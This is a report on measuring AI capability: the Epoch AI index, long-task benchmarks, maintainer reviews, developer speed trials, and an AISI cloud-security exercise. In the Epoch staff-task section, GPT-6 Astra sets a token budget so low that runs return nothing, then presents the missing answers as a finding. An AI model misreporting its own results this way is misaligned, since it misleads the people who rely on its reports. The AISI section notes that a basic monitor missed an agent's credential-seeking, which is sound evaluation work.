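Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. The old model has a capability of 130 and scored 50% on the old benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 130. The middle model scored 80% on it, which is odds of 4 to 1, so its capability is ln(4)/0.1, or 13.9 points, above that difficulty. It scored 20% on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 13.9 points above the model's capability, at 157.7. The new model scored 50% on the new benchmark, so its capability is also 157.7. The old and new models never took the same test, but the formula predicts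 that the new model would score 94% on the old benchmark.

This estimate depends on both the middle model's scores and the assumed slopes. If a short time limit had cut the middle model's score on the new benchmark to 10%, the new model's estimated capability would be 165.8, eight points higher, even though its own score hadn't changed. With a slope of 0.05 on the new benchmark, the estimate would be 171.6. The example has to assume the slopes because four scores aren't enough to work them out.

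Epoch AI has far more data, and estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together. An early version of its index used 1,123 scores from 147 models. To be included, a model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because outside that range models of very different ability get almost the same score.

Benchmark builders often choose tasks that current models fail, as Feng and colleagues did for LongCLI-Bench. This can bias comparisons between model generations, even with more data. Some of the failures are due to chance, so a model tested during selection may score lower on the finished benchmark than it should. The benchmark then seems harder than it is, and the next generation gets too much credit for solving it.

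Links are also weaker when few models have been tested on the same benchmarks. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch AI index, with about 300 models, mostly from public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few scores link the public-data models to the internal benchmarks, so Anthropic's figures aren't comparable with the public ones. If a Claude model scored 170 on one index and a competitor scored 168 on the other, a reader could not tell which was ahead.

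### What a difference of five points means

Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 and a score of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) described Fable 5.2 and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra as the index's top two models.

A five-point lead for Fable 5.2 over GPT-6 Astra can look large or trivial depending on the benchmark. If GPT-6 Astra scores 50%, the predicted score for Fable 5.2 is 60% with a slope of 0.08 and 74% with a slope of 0.21. If GPT-6 Astra already scores 95%, the predicted score is only 98%, even with the steeper slope.

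Five points also represents a little over four months of progress at the frontier, since Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. According to Epoch AI, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. This is fairly consistent with the four-month figure, since horizons on version 1.1 doubled every 4.3 months from 2023. But the scale has no meaningful zero, so a score of 174 doesn't mean that a model is 3% more capable than one at 169.

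In the September data, Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. If the November scores are about as uncertain, the intervals for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra overlap slightly. Fable 5.2 is still probably ahead, because both scores are measured relative to the same two fixed models, so some errors would move both in the same direction.

Scores also change after publication. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, three fewer than in November. Claude Opus 5 had 159 at its July launch (Latent Space, 2026) and 161.6 in the September data. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. Epoch AI also adds benchmarks, including seven mentioned in July in *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026), and has replaced its original statistical method.

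Scores are only safe to compare if they come from the same calculation. For example, using GPT-6 Astra's first score would give Fable 5.2 a lead of eight points instead of five.

### Whether one number is enough

The index treats capability as a single quantity, but models have different strengths. Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. In Jaeho Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167). Its mathematics score of 170 contributed a lot to its overall lead. A company that chose a coding agent by the overall index would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score.

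Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same pattern in most generations of Claude, although the weakness in mathematics may be shrinking. Such patterns can distort the links between benchmarks. If the middle model in the example were a Claude model, and the old benchmark tested coding while the new one tested mathematics, its low score on the new benchmark would partly reflect its weakness in mathematics. The formula would attribute the whole low score to the benchmark's difficulty and overrate the next model.

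The index can't show whether coding and security ability improve together. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index contains almost no security benchmarks, so Epoch AI calculates a separate security score by adding 34 of them. It then scales each specialised score to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. This scaling would hide a long period in which security ability grew faster than coding ability, but a sudden jump by one model remains visible, such as Mythos Preview's seven-month lead over the security trend.

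Direct comparisons suggest that security ability roughly follows general capability. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on single security tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on "The Last Ones". GLM-5.2's general score in the September index is 152, between Opus 4.5 at 150 and Opus 4.6 at 155. Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, which both have general scores of about 153, completed no scenarios on CyScenarioBench, while Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158, completed 16.6%.

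This pattern is based on only a handful of models, and Mythos Preview's jump is a clear exception to it. A model can also be better at some security skills than others, as GPT-6 Astra's results on evasion showed. A general score gives a reasonable first guess at a model's security ability, but it is a poor substitute for a security test.

### Running every model on one setup

Testers can avoid linking benchmarks by giving every model the same tasks, scaffold and limits. AISI does this for its security horizons, and McFadyen and colleagues did it with six models. Testers then don't have to assume that coding and mathematics draw on one ability. If a newer model solves more tasks, they can rule out a change in tasks or budget as the reason.

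A fixed test is useful only over a limited range of model ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off between the width of that range and precision. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test separates models near that level well but barely separates much weaker or stronger ones. Spreading the questions over a wider range of difficulty leaves fewer at each level, which makes the results noisier.

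Epoch AI's slopes show roughly how long a benchmark can stay useful. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, the best models would cross that range in about 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but few benchmarks cover a wide enough span of models, which limited the analysis. It also warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check than programming and mathematics.

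Testing every generation under identical conditions isn't necessarily fair. A scaffold written for 2024 models may hold back a 2026 model, and a small token budget hides more of a new model's ability than an old one's. Testing many models is also expensive. Ten models would cost about $47,000 to test on Terminal-Bench 4.0 if each run cost as much as Opus 5.5's, and the tester would have to pay again when the tasks changed.

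When two or three successive models are all still available, rerunning them gives better evidence than linking scores across tests. Over longer periods, testers usually have to rely on links, which are strongest when several models from different companies have been run on both the old and the new test. Open-weight models are useful for linking because anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it after its developer stops offering it. Developers can withdraw the strongest closed models, so a tester who wants to use one as a link has to run it on the new benchmark before it is withdrawn.

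## How scores relate to short tasks and real work

Scores don't show what a test measures, even if every model takes it under the same conditions. Short tasks are much cheaper to run, so long ones are worth the money only if they measure something that short ones don't. People also want to know whether an agent with a high score will be useful in an ordinary job, where nobody has prepared the task or written a grader.

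### Long tasks compared with their parts

An agent that succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), even if working for longer adds no difficulty. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Benchmarking the Residual* to argue that a low score on a long task is not by itself evidence of a special weakness on long tasks. If the agent completed all four only 10% of the time, the buildup of ordinary errors could not fully explain the low score.

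Their proposal is to measure that shortfall. The tester divides a long task into stages, each with its own tests, and starts the agent on every stage from a correct copy of the earlier work. Multiplying the success rates for the stages gives an expected rate for the whole task. The "horizon residual" compares this with the rate in full, uninterrupted attempts:

residual = ln( expected success rate / observed success rate )

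In the example, the residual is ln(0.41 / 0.10), or 1.41. A residual of zero would mean the full task was as hard as expected from its stages. A negative residual would mean the agent did better on the full task than predicted, perhaps because it went back and corrected earlier mistakes.

A tester can also calculate the residual stage by stage. If the four repairs contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the 0.6 means that the agent's success rate on the third repair fell from 80% to 44% (0.8 / e^0.6). The cause may be earlier, though, because a mistake in the first repair might do no harm until the third.

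Measuring the residual takes many attempts. Peng and colleagues' approximate formula gives a standard error of about 0.71 in this example for 20 attempts at each stage and 20 at the full task, so the 95% interval would run from almost zero to 2.8. With 100 full attempts, the standard error would fall to 0.37, but long attempts are expensive. Peng and colleagues ran no experiment of their own, and they found no published study that had carried out the whole procedure.

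ChainSWE has 304 bugs from 54 projects, arranged in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier repairs. Of 663 failures on later bugs in a chain, 318 were on bugs that the same agent had fixed when it started from correct code. Some of those 318 failures may be due to chance, since an agent that fixes a bug once can fail on a second try, but chance is much less likely to explain the 22-point drop in the average fix rate.

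The other study, SWE-Milestone, covers 98 development milestones in seven projects. Agents scored about 80% or higher when they started each milestone from a prepared copy of the project, but the best score for continuous work was 38%. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one agent's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. If the score is the share of milestones completed, the project has 14 milestones (the average), and one failure makes all later milestones fail, compounding would reduce 93.2% to about 61%. More than half of the drop would then need another explanation.

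However, prepared copies may make the separate stages too easy. A correct copy shows the agent how the original programmers organised the earlier work, and separate attempts may allow more total time than one continuous attempt. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend dividing each task in several reasonable ways and drawing a conclusion only if the residual has the same sign in all of them.

Ordinary benchmark results are harder to interpret. To save space, the scaffold in SWE-Marathon sometimes summarised the agent's record partway through an attempt. None of the 71 attempts with a summary succeeded, while 8.9% of the others did. The summaries may have lost important details, or attempts that were already going badly may have run long enough to need one.

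### Making the same task longer

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gradually lengthened tasks to find where agents begin to fail. In their benchmark, HORIZON, a task's length is the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. Finding and buying headphones on a shopping site has a length of eight, even if a real agent takes more actions. To make tasks longer, the researchers either added required steps or joined several tasks. They collected more than 3,100 attempts at over 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

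Success rates stayed fairly stable or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. If every step had the same chance of failing, the first few extra steps would lower the success rate by the most percentage points, and later steps would lower it by less. A late, sharp drop therefore suggests that the added steps were harder, or that the agent's earlier work had made them harder. HORIZON can't separate these explanations because it doesn't calculate the overall success rate that success on the separate steps would predict. The evidence is also weaker for websites and robots, where success collapsed after so few extensions that a constant chance of failure per step might produce much the same pattern.

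A language model then sorted the failures into seven categories. About 72.5% arose during the work, from causes such as poor planning, misread instructions or building on an earlier mistake. The other 27.5% came from false assumptions, limited memory or forgetting a rule that was still in the record. Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger models alone probably won't solve these problems.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The published curves are for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both more than a year old, and agents have since completed much longer tasks, such as rebuilding gotree in 14 hours. The failure labels are also uncertain. When two experts labelled the same 40 failures, their agreement score was 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The labels were also assigned after the failures, so they describe what went wrong but don't prove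 what caused it.

Long tasks seem to measure something that short tasks don't when an agent has to build on its own work, and ChainSWE is the best evidence of this. There is less evidence in security. GLM-5.2 was further behind closed models on AISI's simulated network than on single-skill tasks, but nobody has published results for the same attack steps attempted both separately and in sequence. Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests single steps as well as whole operations, could provide that comparison.

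### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A maintainer is a programmer who decides which changes a project accepts. Automatic tests check what the code does, but maintainers also care whether other people can read it and whether it follows the project's conventions. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers' decisions differ from test results. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 repairs written by AI, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each repair.

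The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs and accepted only 68%, although the projects had once accepted all of them. Some rejections evidently reflect differences of opinion or changed standards, so METR measured the models against 68% instead of 100%. For example, if an agent passes the tests on 50 of 100 tasks and maintainers accept 17 of those repairs, its adjusted acceptance rate is 17% / 0.68, or 25%.

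Across five models, the adjusted rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score. About half of the repairs that passed the tests would not have been good enough for the projects. Some only had poor style, but others broke something else or failed to fix the reported problem. The repairs that failed to fix the problem are consistent with Rajan's finding that the benchmark's tests sometimes accept wrong repairs.

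It is less clear whether the gap between test scores and acceptance rates is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that had held the record, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence of a trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. Later models may have closed more of the gap.

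The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the style problems. The study therefore shows that a test score overstates how much AI code a project could use without further work, but it doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code.

An earlier METR comparison, from August 2025, used 18 tasks whose human solutions averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the maintainers' study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's staff judged none of that work ready to merge. With only about seven passes, this result could have occurred by chance even if the true acceptance rate were as high as 35%. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the code.

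### Whether AI makes developers faster

A repair that a maintainer rejects may still save time if a programmer can quickly correct it. In early 2025, METR tested whether AI saved time for 16 experienced developers working on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. It randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. The best models at the time could already solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

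That trial is out of date because the developers used tools from early 2025. METR ran a second trial later that year and reported the results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considered these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of them said they had withheld some tasks for that reason. If a developer expects AI to cut a job from ten hours to two, they are unlikely to submit it to a trial where they may have to do it without AI. The trial then contains too few of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR decided to change the design because this problem would get worse as the tools improved.

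The second trial is good evidence that the 2025 slowdown no longer applies to developers in general, but it gives no usable figure for how today's models affect their speed. A coding benchmark can't provide one either, because it doesn't count the time people spend explaining a task, waiting for the agent and checking its work.

### Agents at work in OpenAI and Epoch AI

OpenAI has begun to estimate how often agents complete the tasks its own researchers give them. The latest figures come from its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks estimated to take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

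These tasks are real work, and the models were current. But OpenAI estimated both how hard the tasks were and how often its own agents succeeded, and outsiders can't check either estimate. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. If they learned which tasks agents do well and stopped assigning the others, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same.

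Success rates also vary by kind of task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks researchers give them.

Counting only unaided work leaves out tasks that agents finished with some help. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, discussing a September OpenAI report, says that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI notes that the September charts also excluded uncertain outcomes. If, for example, agents succeeded on 40 tasks, failed on 47 and had unclear results on 13, the reported success rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 53%. The November figures use a revised method, so one can't simply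 combine them with September's.

Epoch AI tested models on its staff's regular work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. However, the work on every task would have needed revision or been unacceptable if an employee had submitted it. The 65% reflects partial credit, and under an all-or-nothing rule the score would be zero.

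The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. An automatic grader could easily miss this mistake if it checked only that the experiment had run and the report contained results.

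In November, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong reports that none met the employee standard, even though the first two lead Epoch AI's general index. The result partly reflects the choice of tasks. Epoch AI had removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. Dropping each task once models can do it will always make automation look distant. The tasks also come from one small research organisation, so the results may not apply to other employers.

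Models also struggled with the open-ended tasks that Kinniment and colleagues set.

### Defensive work on real systems

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI tested whether models could find security faults in its own cloud research platform. AISI used a separate copy of the platform, with the same defences but no real data. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher should not be able to see.

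AISI compared three methods. In the first, a coding agent read the platform's source code and reported possible faults. In the second, an agent tested the running system by itself. In the third, a security researcher worked with a model and approved each of its actions.

Having the model read the source code was the easiest method to set up and produced the most reports of serious faults, but it took the most staff time in the end. Many of the faults were impossible to exploit or less serious than the model suggested. Some were deliberate compromises, and protections elsewhere in the code already dealt with others. AISI needed its most experienced engineers to sort the reports.

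Both of the other methods found a serious, previously unnoticed fault that let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found all five steps using less than £150 of tokens, and the entire project used less than £1,000. AISI has since fixed the fault.

The case study is strong evidence that current methods can find faults worth fixing, because nobody had planted the fault it describes and AISI confirmed it on a running system. It can't give a success rate, because AISI doesn't say how many reports were correct. AISI also doesn't say which models it used or what a human team would have found in the same two weeks. It chose the target, ran the search and judged the results itself, though it had little to gain from announcing a serious fault in its own platform.

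The exercise also tested AISI's monitoring, which was not possible in its simulated networks without active defenders. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, but a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. A team using the more advanced system might therefore have responded to an agent that the basic one missed.

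AISI also worked on a similar case study with the UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre. Confirmed results from other software are mixed. On curl, Claude Mythos Preview reported more false alarms than real faults, but a less heavily audited program would probably contain more faults to find.

### Where benchmarks and field evidence agree

The studies of real work differ in who chose the tasks, who judged the results and how recent the models were.

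| Study | Who chose the tasks | Who judged success | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, maintainers' reviews | Builders of SWE-bench Verified | Project maintainers | Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025 |
| METR, second speed trial | The developers taking part | Working time | Tools from late 2025 |
| OpenAI, research tasks | Its researchers, in their daily work | OpenAI | In use in October 2026 |
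| Epoch AI, staff tasks | Epoch AI | Epoch AI | Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| AISI, cloud systems | AISI | AISI's engineers | Not named |

No study used outside judges to assess current models. The maintainers in METR's study were the most independent judges, but they reviewed work from the oldest models in the table.

Benchmarks and field evidence both show that agents are improving quickly and do best on clearly defined work. They also show roughly the same pace. Placing OpenAI's two success rates for October at the middle of their time ranges and drawing METR's curve through them gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours for unaided work. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes, so the horizon doubled roughly every five months. METR's estimate from its own tasks is 3.6 months. The two rates are compatible, given that each curve for OpenAI's data rests on only two points and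 that researchers may have changed what they delegated.

The levels are much further apart. METR's best figure for public models is 27 hours, about twelve times the 2.2 hours for OpenAI's research tasks. Part of the difference comes from the definitions. OpenAI counts a task as failed if a person had to step in even once, and METR times people who are new to the code, whereas OpenAI's researchers presumably know theirs. But METR's tasks also have clear instructions and answers a program can check, and Epoch AI's results suggest that models still do much worse on tasks that lack these.

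For security, the cloud exercise supports one conclusion drawn from tests on simulated networks, that current models can connect several steps into a working attack. It also showed how much of experts' time false alarms can take up.

Coding benchmarks similarly leave out the cost of human review. If maintainers reject half of the repairs that pass the tests, they have to review two for every one they accept. An agent might fix the library's loan program for $14, but if a programmer needs three hours to check the work, the programmer's time accounts for most of the cost of the repair.
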